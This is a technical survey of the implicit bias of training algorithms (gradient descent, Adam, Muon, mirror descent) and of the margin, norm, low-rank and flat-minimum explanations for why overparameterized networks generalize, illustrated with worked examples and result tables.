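Researchers had discovered the L1 case years earlier through boosting, which builds an accurate classifier by adding up many weak ones. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, amounts to coordinate descent on the exponential loss, with one weight for each weak classifier. Its ability to generalize puzzled researchers, and in 1998 Robert Schapire and colleagues attributed it to large margins. Later work, including a 2013 paper by Matus Telgarsky, proved that with small steps AdaBoost converges to the maximum L1 margin. In 2004 Saharon Rosset and colleagues showed that explicit regularization also leads to maximum-margin solutions. As an L1 or L2 penalty on the weights shrinks to zero, the best solution approaches the maximum margin in the corresponding norm. Soudry and colleagues acknowledged both lines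 of work. Their own theorem applies without a penalty and covers gradient descent, the method then used to train most networks.

Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) report in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* that earlier work showed mirror descent also leads to the maximum margin in the $p$-norm when $\psi$ is the $p$-th power of that norm. They also review ways to speed up convergence. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps the steps from shrinking along with the loss, and the margin then approaches its maximum at a rate of about $1/\sqrt t$ or faster, compared with $1/\log t$ without this normalization.

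The bias of some optimizers doesn't correspond to any fixed norm. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that on separable data these sums stay finite, so the first few steps have a lasting influence. The final direction of the weights can therefore depend on the starting point and the step size.

### Two answers for Adam

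Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers in deep learning, keeps a running average $m_t$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v_t$, of its square. Its update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$, typically $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. When gradients change slowly, $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ is close to $+1$ or $-1$, so Adam resembles sign descent and one would expect it to maximize the L-infinity margin.

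Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?*, proved that Adam maximizes the L2 margin, like gradient descent with or without momentum. They assumed a positive $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator and a full pass over the data at every step. As the loss falls, the gradients eventually become much smaller than $\epsilon$. The denominator is then nearly constant, so the update becomes gradient descent with momentum.

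Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, left out $\epsilon$ and found that Adam converges to the solution with the largest L-infinity margin. They used the full data at each step, with decreasing step sizes. They argued that leaving out $\epsilon$ describes practice better, because people rarely train until the gradients are as small as $\epsilon$. Without $\epsilon$, Adam also converges much faster, with an error that can fall roughly like $t^{-1/3}$. Fan and colleagues extended the result to any number of classes. When they included $\epsilon$ in experiments, Adam first approached the L-infinity solution and later turned towards the L2 one.

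The dispute is therefore about time scales, which Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out for small $\epsilon$ in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. If the step size decreases like $1/\sqrt t$, Adam's updates start to resemble gradient steps after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)^2$. For $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, that is about 340 times a constant that depends on the data. But the classifier still has nearly the largest possible L-infinity margin then. The number of steps needed to come close to the best L2 margin grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$, whose exponent Fan and Szepesvári did not determine. By the time the updates change, the weights have a length of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and afterwards they move so slowly that their direction takes very long to change. With step sizes that decrease like $1/t$, this change of direction takes exponentially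 many steps. It can improve or worsen predictions on new data, depending on the dataset.

For full-batch training of ordinary length, this favours the L-infinity solution. But most people train with Adam on small batches, and Baek, Song and Yun (2025) showed in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that this can remove the L-infinity bias even when $\epsilon = 0$. They used one example per step on data such as $(1,1,1,1)$, $(2,2,2,-2)$, $(3,3,-3,-3)$ and $(4,-4,4,-4)$, where all entries of an example have the same absolute value. The gradient from a single example is a multiple of that example, so its squared entries are all equal. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ then rescales the step without changing its direction, and Adam converges to the maximum L2-margin solution if the loss goes to zero. Full-batch Adam converges to the L-infinity solution on the same data. On other data sets,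 one-example Adam can favour a norm that depends on the data.

Small batches cause a similar problem for steepest descent with steps of fixed size. If each step uses one example, an easy example moves the weights as far as a hard one, so the hardest examples no longer dominate. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, found that without momentum, only full batches guarantee success on every separable data set. Momentum averages over recent batches and brings the margin close to the maximum, and the remaining gap shrinks with larger batches or longer averages. A correction that uses the full gradient once per pass through the data recovers the exact maximum at any batch size, but convergence is slower. Baek and colleagues proved that sign descent with momentum reaches the maximum L-infinity margin at any batch size if the average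 is long enough. This result is stronger, but it assumes that the batches come in a fixed cycle, whereas Li and colleagues shuffle them at random. Plain SGD keeps its L2 bias at any batch size without these corrections if the steps are small enough.

### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon, a newer optimizer for language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Let the gradient be $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, with its singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. In its ideal form, Muon replaces $G$ with $UV^\top$, which sets every singular value to 1. Without momentum, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Fan and colleagues proved that on separable data with any number of classes, it maximizes the margin relative to that norm.

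Computing $UV^\top$ exactly is expensive for large matrices, so the software approximates it. It divides $G$ by $\lVert G\rVert_F + \epsilon$, where $\lVert G\rVert_F$ is the root of the sum of all squared entries and $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$. It then applies the polynomial

$$p(s) = 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

to the singular values five times, which brings most of them near 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this version ends up maximizing the ordinary L2 margin instead. When $G$ is tiny, dividing by $\epsilon$ leaves tiny singular values, for which the cubic and quintic terms hardly matter. If $\lVert G\rVert_F = 10^{-12}$, the largest singular value is at most $10^{-5}$ after the division. Five rounds multiply it by about $3.4445^5 \approx 485$, which gives 0.005 instead of 1. All the singular values grow by the same factor, so the update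 is just a multiple of the gradient.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the options with one training example, the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Weights in the ratio 2 to 1 maximize the L2 margin, and equal weights maximize the spectral margin. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero is not enough to restore the spectral solution. One round of a simpler cubic polynomial, $\tfrac32 s - \tfrac12 s^3$, gives a ratio of 1.57, which maximizes neither margin. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin by increasing the number of rounds in proportion to the logarithm of training time.

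Their theorem has the same weakness as the L2 result for Adam, since it describes a limit that a training run of normal length may never approach. For the logistic loss without momentum, its guarantee also requires a very small step size, below about $10^{-9}$ with the default settings and inputs of norm 1. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

### From linear models to networks

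A linear model's features and their scale are fixed before training, and the scale affects which solution gradient descent finds. Recording the second input of the worked equation in units one tenth as large changes the training input to $(1,20)$. Gradient descent from zero then reaches about $(0.012, 0.249)$ and predicts 0.012 for the input $(1,0)$, where it previously predicted 1. A preference for short weight vectors therefore helps only if the features and their scale suit the problem. In a network, training shapes the features of the later layers, so a theorem about fixed features can't explain why those features suit the problem.

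The minimum-norm proof also fails for networks. The gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$ of the network's output take the place of the training inputs, and they change as the weights move, except in the infinite-width limit of Jacot and colleagues. Even when a network computes only linear functions, gradient descent can therefore select a solution that is small in a different norm, depending on how the weights are arranged, as in a diagonal network.

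A large margin also guarantees less about a network than about a linear classifier, because the generalization bounds for networks are usually loose. For homogeneous networks, whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights, the known theorems show only that gradient descent converges in direction to a stationary point of the margin problem, which may not have the largest margin. Networks with skip connections, such as the residual networks used on CIFAR-10, generally aren't homogeneous, and Vardi wrote in 2022 that their bias was not well understood.

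## What gradient descent selects in nonlinear networks

After linear models, theorists turned first to networks whose output is linear in the input but nonlinear in the weights, because they can sometimes solve such networks exactly.

### The same equation in a diagonal network

In a diagonal network, each input has its own hidden units, and no weight connects it to the units of another input. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a version in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights:

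$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2.$$

Every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at the same value $\alpha$, so the network initially computes zero whatever $\alpha$ is. It can represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but gradient flow on squared error leads it to different solutions.

1. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to $u_i$ is $2u_i$ times its slope with respect to $w_i$. For $v_i$ the factor is $-2v_i$. So when $u_i$ grows by some percentage, $v_i$ shrinks at the same relative rate, and their product stays at $\alpha^2$.
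2. It follows that $u_i = \alpha e^{s_i/2}$ and $v_i = \alpha e^{-s_i/2}$ for some number $s_i$, which gives $w_i = \alpha^2(e^{s_i}-e^{-s_i}) = 2\alpha^2\sinh s_i$.
3. The vector $s$ adds up the slopes with respect to $w$ over the course of training, so it is a weighted sum of the training inputs, as $w$ itself was in the linear model.

For the earlier equation $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, the only training input is $(1,2)$, so $s = (\nu, 2\nu)$ for some number $\nu$, and the equation determines $\nu$.

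| Initial weights $\alpha$ | Solution $(w_1,w_2)$ | Prediction for $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | 0.016 |

If $\alpha$ is large, $s$ stays small, $\sinh s_i$ is close to $s_i$, and the solution approaches $(1,2)$, the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm. If $\alpha$ is tiny, $s$ has to become large. There $\sinh$ grows exponentially, so the more useful input gets nearly all the weight and the solution approaches $(0,2.5)$, the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm. The row for $\alpha = 0.1$ matches the result of multiplicative updates from $(0.01,0.01)$ in the linear model, because squaring the weights turns gradient descent into a multiplicative update.

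Woodworth and colleagues found the exact penalty for every scale in between. If training reaches a perfect fit, it is the one that minimizes

$$Q_\alpha(w) = \alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2.$$

For small $z$, $q(z)$ is close to $z^2/4$, which gives the L2 norm. For large $z$, it behaves like $|z|\log|z|$. The logarithm is then nearly the same for all coefficients, so the penalty is close to a multiple of the L1 norm.

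That logarithm makes the L1 limit hard to reach when two inputs are almost equally useful. In the example, the second coefficient is 100 times the first at $\alpha \approx 0.016$. If the equation were $w_1 + 1.1w_2 = 5$, the same ratio would require $\alpha \approx 2\times10^{-11}$. Deeper diagonal networks, with $w_i = u_i^D - v_i^D$ and $D \ge 3$, approach the L1 solution at much larger $\alpha$.

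The L1 limit is the same at every depth, which surprised Woodworth and colleagues. Weight decay on such a network would instead penalize $\sum_i |w_i|^{2/D}$, which favours sparse solutions more strongly as depth increases. In linear models, training finds the perfect fit whose weights lie closest to their starting values, but this rule fails for this network, even though it is one of the simplest possible. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the penalty that the rule would imply and found that it was similar to the actual penalty but not the same.

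Whether small initial weights help depends on the problem. If only $r$ of $d$ inputs affect the label, the L1 solution needs on the order of $r\log d$ examples to generalize, and the L2 solution on the order of $d$. Ignoring constants, that is about 35 examples versus 1,000 when 5 of 1,000 inputs are relevant. If all the inputs matter about equally, a preference for sparse solutions has no such advantage. Small initial weights also slow training, because the gradient approaches zero as the weights do.

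### Kernel and feature-learning regimes

Large initial weights lead to the L2 solution because the weights barely have to change. At $\alpha = 10$, a coefficient of 2 requires only $u = 10.05$ and $v = 9.95$, a change of half a percent in each. The gradients of the output with respect to the weights, which serve as the network's features, stay almost constant, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a coefficient of 2.5 requires $u$ to grow about 158-fold, and the features change completely.

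Theorists call these two cases the kernel regime, or lazy training, and the rich or feature-learning regime. Early work on the tangent kernel attributed the kernel regime to very large width. In 2019, Lenaic Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach showed that a network of any width enters it if the scale of its output at the start is large enough. Width still matters, because each weight can move less when there are many units. Woodworth and colleagues studied matrices written as a product of two factors with inner dimension $k$, whose entries start with standard deviation $\alpha$. In their experiments, the regime changed near $\alpha^2 k = 1$, so a wide model can be in the kernel regime even if its individual weights start small.

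The balance between layers also has an effect. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) studied diagonal networks whose two layers have separate weights, and found that the sum of the squares of a unit's two starting weights controls the change of regime. Starting weights of 1 and 0.001 have a product of only 0.001, but the sum of their squares is about 500 times that of two equal weights with the same product. Such a network can stay near the kernel regime even though its initial output is tiny. The paper also reports lower test error when the two weights start at the same size.

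To test which regime applies in practice, Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying the standard initial weights by different factors. Every network fitted the training data perfectly. Test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more, hardly better than the 2.7% they got by training only the output layer. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. In these tests the standard scale was just small enough to avoid the kernel regime, so the features could still change, and training was still easy. The wide networks of Neyshabur and colleagues, which generalized without any penalty, therefore seem to have depended on small initial weights as well as on gradient descent.

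The two regimes also produce different curves. When Woodworth and colleagues fitted a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units to data with one input variable, the network joined neighbouring points with straight segments if its initial weights were small, and produced smooth curves resembling cubic splines if they were large.

### The matrix-factorization conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tested whether gradient descent by itself favours a small trace norm (also called the nuclear norm), as Neyshabur and colleagues' analogy with matrices required. They tried to recover a $50\times50$ matrix of rank 2 from 300 measurements by writing it as $UU^\top$ and running gradient descent on $U$. Because $U$ was large enough to produce a matrix of any rank, many matrices fitted the measurements. When gradient descent started close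 to zero and took small steps, it still recovered the matrix well, and its solution had nearly the smallest trace norm of the matrices that fitted.

They conjectured that as the step size and initial weights approach zero, gradient descent always finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. Diagonal matrices commute, and for them the theorem gives the L1 result for squared weights.

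Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found evidence against the conjecture by filling in missing entries of $100\times100$ matrices. When they observed few entries, gradient descent reached matrices with a lower effective rank (a smooth version of rank) but a higher nuclear norm than the solution that minimizes nuclear norm. Products of three or four matrices recovered the hidden matrix more accurately than products of two. When many entries are observed, the lowest-rank solution also has the lowest nuclear norm, which may be why the earlier experiments supported the conjecture.

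Arora and colleagues also explained the effect of depth. For a product of $N$ matrices started near zero, a singular value $\sigma$ grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma^{2-2/N}$. Suppose two singular values are 1 and 0.01 and the loss gradient is equally strong for both. With a single matrix, they grow at the same rate. With two factors, the larger grows 100 times as fast, and with four factors, 1,000 times as fast. A few large singular values can therefore fit the data before the others have grown noticeably.

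Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a case in which low rank and small norm conflict completely. Three entries of a $2\times2$ matrix are known:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} ? & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Consider a 2×2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries should be 1 and whose lower-right entry should be 0, with the upper-left entry missing. Setting the missing entry to 0 gives the smallest nuclear norm. Every matrix that fits exactly has determinant $-1$. But with suitably balanced initial weights, gradient flow on a product of matrices never changes the sign of the determinant, and under common random initializations that sign is positive half the time. If the determinant stays positive as the off-diagonal entries approach 1, the product of the diagonal entries must stay above roughly 1. When the lower-right entry is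 0.01, the missing entry must therefore be at least about 100. As the loss goes to zero, the missing entry and every norm of the matrix go to infinity, while the effective rank falls towards 1, its lowest possible value.

The original conjecture assumed that training converges to a finite matrix, so this case did not strictly refute it. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gave a counterexample with a finite solution. In a $4\times4$ problem, a rank-2 matrix with a nuclear norm of 400 fits the data, but gradient flow from infinitesimal weights converges to a rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

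For matrix factorization, a greedy search for low rank describes gradient descent better than minimizing any norm does. Razin and Cohen found a similar bias towards low rank in tensor factorization, which corresponds to a certain kind of nonlinear network. This bias doesn't extend to ReLU networks in general. Vardi cites a proof that, with squared error, gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks isn't biased towards low-rank weight matrices, at least on small data sets.

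### A ReLU unit whose bias no penalty captures

Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir proved in 2021 that even for a single ReLU unit, $f(x) = \max(w\cdot x, 0)$, the implicit bias cannot be written as a penalty. Such a penalty would be a function $R(w)$ for which, whenever gradient flow from zero reaches a perfect fit, that fit has the lowest $R$ of all perfect fits. They showed that any such $R$ must take the same value at every $w$ other than zero, so it cannot be used to predict which nonzero fit gradient flow reaches.

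The flat half of the ReLU causes the difficulty. An example with label 0 fits as soon as $w\cdot x$ is negative, no matter by how much, and from then on it doesn't affect training. The final weights therefore depend on which examples were active and for how long. If the nonlinear function always rises, even slightly, gradient flow finds the perfect fit closest to its starting point, as in a linear model.

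The theorem rules out an exact description by one function that works for all data sets, but not an approximate one. Vardi and Shamir also showed that the weights reached by gradient flow are at most twice as long as those of the shortest perfect fit. Under the usual norm-based bound, they therefore need at most four times as many examples for the same guarantee. For some data sets, an exact description is possible. If the training inputs are perpendicular to each other and the initial weights are suitable, gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks finds the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm of the weights.

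### Margins in homogeneous networks

Theorists know more about classification, because with the logistic loss the weights keep growing after the network has fitted its data, and this growth gradually removes the influence of the initial weights. A network is homogeneous of order $D$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^D$. A ReLU network without offsets or skip connections is homogeneous, and its order is its number of layers. Doubling every weight of such a network with three layers multiplies its outputs by eight without changing the predicted labels.

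The useful quantity is therefore the normalized margin, $\min_i m_i/\lVert\theta\rVert^D$, where $m_i = y_i f_\theta(x_i)$. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. Their argument for gradient flow, with $\rho = \lVert\theta\rVert$ and the loss $\mathcal L = \sum_i e^{-m_i}$, runs as follows.

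1. Homogeneity gives $\theta\cdot\nabla m_i = D\,m_i$. No $m_i$ can be smaller than $\log(1/\mathcal L)$, so $\rho\,\rho' = D\sum_i m_i e^{-m_i} \ge D\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)$, where $\rho'$ is the speed at which the weights move outward.
2. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. That is $\rho'^2 + s^2$, where $s$ is the speed of sideways movement.
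3. Combining the two,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac{1}{\mathcal L} \;\ge\; D\,\frac{\rho'}{\rho} + D\,\frac{s^2}{\rho\,\rho'}.$$

The first term on the right is the growth rate of $\rho^D$, so $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ grows at least as fast as $\rho^D$, and faster whenever the direction changes. The ratio $\log(1/\mathcal L)/\rho^D$ therefore never decreases, and the difference between it and the normalized margin goes to zero as the weights grow.

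Maximizing the normalized margin is the same as finding the shortest weight vector that gives every example $m_i \ge 1$. Lyu and Li showed that any direction the weights keep returning to is a stationary point of this problem, also called a KKT point. After rescaling, such a point satisfies

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\nabla m_i(\theta), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

with $\lambda_i = 0$ for every example whose $m_i$ exceeds 1. Informally, no small change to the weights can shorten them, to first order, without pushing some example below 1.

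Their proof left open whether the direction of the weights converges, and they gave an artificial homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from standard homogeneous layers by showing that the direction travels only a finite distance. The normalized margin of every training example therefore converges too. Ji and Telgarsky also trained a network with 10,000 hidden units. Its decision boundary kept changing long after the network had fitted the data and ended far from the maximum-margin solution for the initial tangent kernel, so even this width had not kept the network in the kernel regime.

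In a linear model, the only stationary point is the maximum-margin separator. Vardi, Shamir and Nathan Srebro pointed out that in a network, a stationary point need not have even a locally maximal margin. For example, if the diagonal network is trained on the single example $(1,2)$ with label $+1$, and both $v$ weights are zero, the condition is $u_1^2 + 2u_2^2 \ge 1$. The point $u = (1,0)$ is stationary, but raising $u_2$ to a small $\varepsilon$ allows $u_1^2$ to fall by $2\varepsilon^2$, which shortens the weights. The best solution is $(0, 0.71)$. Training ends at $(1,0)$ if $u_2$ starts at exactly zero, because its gradient is then zero. A random start avoids this, but a ReLU unit can by chance output zero on every training example, and it is then stuck in a similar way.

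For linear networks, the answer is more definite and depends on the architecture. Vardi reports that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the maximum L2 margin, while diagonal networks with $k$ layers favour a large margin relative to the sparsity-promoting $2/k$ quasi-norm. On the same example, the fully connected network's direction is $(1,2)$ and a diagonal network's is $(0,1)$, so they give the input $(3,-1)$ opposite labels.

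For nonlinear networks, Lyu and Li showed that the final direction of the weights is the maximum-margin solution for the tangent kernel at that direction. So the trained network separates the training data with the largest margin its learned features allow, but they didn't show which features the network learns or why those features suit new data.

It also describes a limit that training approaches extremely slowly. The length of the weights grows like $(\log t)^{1/D}$, so in a ten-layer network, going from a thousand steps to a million increases it by only about 7%. Lyu and Li sped this up by raising the step size as the loss fell. On MNIST their loss dropped below $10^{-800}$, the normalized margin became several times larger, and the network became noticeably more robust to small changes in its inputs. Ordinary training stops long before that. If training of a diagonal classifier stops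 at a fixed loss such as $10^{-10}$ and the initial weights were large enough, the classifier is still biased toward a small L2 norm, as in the kernel regime.

### Offsets and skip connections

In a network with offsets or skip connections, some parts of the output grow more slowly than others as the weights grow. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the margin theorem to networks in which the slower-growing parts are of lower order, which they call near-homogeneous. These include ResNets without batch normalization, and networks with offsets or common smooth alternatives to the ReLU.

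Their theorem requires a lower starting loss than the homogeneous theorem does, so that the margins outweigh the lower-order parts. From then on, the normalized margin rises almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges. The limiting direction is a stationary point of a margin problem if the network is also smooth enough, which excludes ReLU. The results hold for gradient descent with any fixed step size, once the loss is small enough for that step size.

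The margin problem concerns a simplified network, though,

$$f_{\mathrm H}(\theta;x) = \lim_{r\to\infty}\frac{f(r\theta;x)}{r^{M}},$$

where $M$ is the order of the fastest-growing part. A residual block adds its input $x$ to a function $g(x)$ that depends on the weights. As the weights grow, $g$ outgrows $x$, so the skip connection disappears from the limit. Engineers added skip connections because they make a great difference at ordinary weight sizes. A 50-layer ResNet has $M = 50$, and by the theorem's growth rate, doubling the length of its weights would eventually require $\log t$ to increase by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. For such a network the rising margin is probably more informative than the limit. The theorem also excludes normalization layers and the softmax attention used in most language models.

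### How weight decay changes the implicit bias

Most of these theorems assume training without an explicit penalty, but engineers commonly use weight decay. In *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025) added explicit regularization to the continuous version of mirror descent. They found that the regularization has lasting effects on the geometry of training and can change the type of implicit bias, shift its position and shrink its range. Their analysis covers matrix sensing, a single attention layer and LoRA, which fine-tunes large models by training a low-rank change to their weights.

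In the diagonal network, weight decay can change the type of bias. Without it, the product $u_i v_i$ stays at $\alpha^2$ throughout training. A penalty $\lambda\sum_i(u_i^2+v_i^2)$ shrinks both weights at the same relative rate, so after time $t$ the product is $\alpha^2 e^{-4\lambda t}$, as if the weights had started at $\alpha e^{-2\lambda t}$. Suppose the weights start at $\alpha = 1$, and weight decay runs until this effective scale is 0.1 and is then switched off. If training continues to a perfect fit of $w_1+2w_2=5$, the network reaches $(0.16, 2.42)$, instead of the $(0.92, 2.04)$ it would reach without weight decay. The bias has moved from nearly L2 towards L1, and this change remains after weight decay is switched off.

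Leaving weight decay on would also favour a small L1 norm here, but the network would fit the training data less well. Jacobs and colleagues proposed switching it off partway through training, and in their experiments this could improve generalization.

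## Flat minima, step size and gradient noise

Most theorems about nonlinear networks describe gradient flow, or gradient descent on the whole training set. In practice, engineers take finite steps and estimate each gradient from a small random batch. Since 2016, many researchers have argued that finite steps and gradient noise help by steering training towards flat minima, regions of weight space where the loss stays low when the weights are perturbed. The claim that flat minima generalize better is older and began as an argument about description length.

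### A box of equally good weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reasoned, as Hinton and van Camp had, that a weight takes few bits to describe if it can vary widely without harming the fit. Around any weight vector with an acceptable training error, they imagined a box in which the error stays acceptable. If the box extends a distance $\Delta w_i$ on either side of weight $i$, describing the weights takes about

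$$B = -\sum_i \log \Delta w_i$$

bits, up to a constant. Their algorithm, flat minimum search, minimizes the training error plus a multiple of $B$.

Measuring the true box would be too expensive, so they estimated its size from the slopes of the outputs. They also required that every weight's perturbation affect the outputs equally. With $W$ weights, one output $o$ and a tolerated squared change $\epsilon$ in that output, this gives

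$$\Delta w_i = \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}}{W\,|\partial o/\partial w_i|}.$$

A weight with a tenth of the influence on the output needs only a tenth of the precision, which saves 3.3 bits. Minimizing $B$ requires second derivatives, but a known method keeps the amount of computation on the same order as ordinary training.

In one test of flat minimum search, networks learned from 200 noisy examples to decide whether a point lay to the right of a line. Because of the noise, no network could achieve an error rate below 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way exceeded this minimum by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, while ten trained with flat minimum search exceeded it by at most 0.25. The search left only one hidden unit active, with an input weight of 30 or −30. Weight decay would have heavily penalized such a large weight, so a preference for flatness is not the same as a preference for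 small weights. On predictions of the German stock index, flat minimum search did up to 63% better than the best of ordinary training, weight decay and pruning, although one of the three data sets had only 24 training examples.

Their theoretical argument assumes that the true relation can be modelled without setting every weight exactly, which is part of what the argument is meant to show. Their longer 1997 article, *Flat Minima*, describes the method as using a prior over functions instead of weights.

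### Large batches and sharp minima

The idea attracted wide attention when engineers wanted to spread training over many processors. Large batches make this easier, but engineers had noticed that they often gave worse test accuracy. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues compared batches of 256 examples with batches containing 10% of the training data, training until the loss stopped improving. They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the solution for the highest loss. The table gives the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss, for a box that extends $0.001(|w_i|+1)$ on either side of each weight $w_i$.

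| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 30 | 259 |
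| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 13 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. The large-batch solutions were steep in only about 5% of directions. The small-batch solutions lay three to ten times as far from the starting weights as the large-batch ones. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of narrow valleys but not out of wide ones. They supported this by training with small batches first and then switching to large ones. Switching early gave a sharp, less accurate solution, but switching late enough gave a flat, accurate one.

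Another of their results fits the explanation less well. When the deep network was trained on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, large batches reached 90.26% accuracy, about the same as small batches, but the sharpness was still 469. A minimum that was sharp by this measure could therefore generalize about as well as the small-batch solution.

Batch size also changes how many updates training takes. One pass through 50,000 images takes 196 updates with batches of 256, but ten with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argued that longer training could close the gap. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports experiments in which adjusting the number of updates removed the gap completely. It also reports no loss of accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images, when the step size grew in proportion to the batch size and training began with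 smaller steps.

### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected that common definitions of flatness depend on which weights a network uses to represent its function. Multiplying a ReLU layer's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the function unchanged but can greatly change the curvature of the loss.

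Take one ReLU unit with input weight $a$ and output weight $b$, and a single training example with input 1 and label 1. As long as $a$ is positive, the loss is

$$E(a,b) = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2,$$

so every point on the curve $ab=1$ is a perfect fit. Theorists usually define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. On this curve it equals $a^2+b^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ have sharpness 2, $(10, 0.1)$ have sharpness 100, and $(100, 0.01)$ have sharpness 10,000. All three compute the same function and so generalize equally well.

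Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of a ReLU network with some curvature has an equivalent minimum that is arbitrarily sharp. The volume of the flat region is not a useful measure either, because it is always infinite for a network with one hidden layer. In the example, the low-loss strip around $ab=1$ gets narrower as $a$ grows, but its total area is infinite. Keskar and colleagues' box measure also fails, because one can shrink a layer's weights until a small perturbation is enough to set them to zero.

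They traced the problem to a step in the original argument. Hinton and van Camp's code length compares two distributions over the weights, and rewriting both in new coordinates doesn't change it. Flatness measures only the width of one distribution, without comparing it to the other.

The objection shows that flatness measured this way cannot by itself determine how well a function generalizes. Flatness may still predict generalization among the solutions that training finds, since ordinary training may never reach the rescaled ones.

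### Measures that ignore rescaling

Several groups corrected the definition of flatness. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared length of its weights. In the example, the curvature with respect to $a$ is $b^2$, and multiplying it by $a^2$ gives 1 everywhere on the curve. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves a similar invariance for a layer of a deep ReLU network.

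Adaptive sharpness instead uses perturbations proportional to each weight's size. If both weights in the example can change by up to 10%, the product $ab$ can rise from 1 to at most 1.21, and the loss to 0.022, however the product is split between the weights. For classifiers, scaling up all the outputs of a network that fits its data still lowers both the loss and the sharpness. Dividing the outputs by their spread corrects this.

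In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. For the main analysis they chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, batch size and step size, and trained the resulting 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same loss. They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure correctly ranks every pair of networks by generalization gap and −1 if it ranks every pair wrongly. A second score averages the correlations among networks that differ in only one setting.

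| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness, unscaled | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
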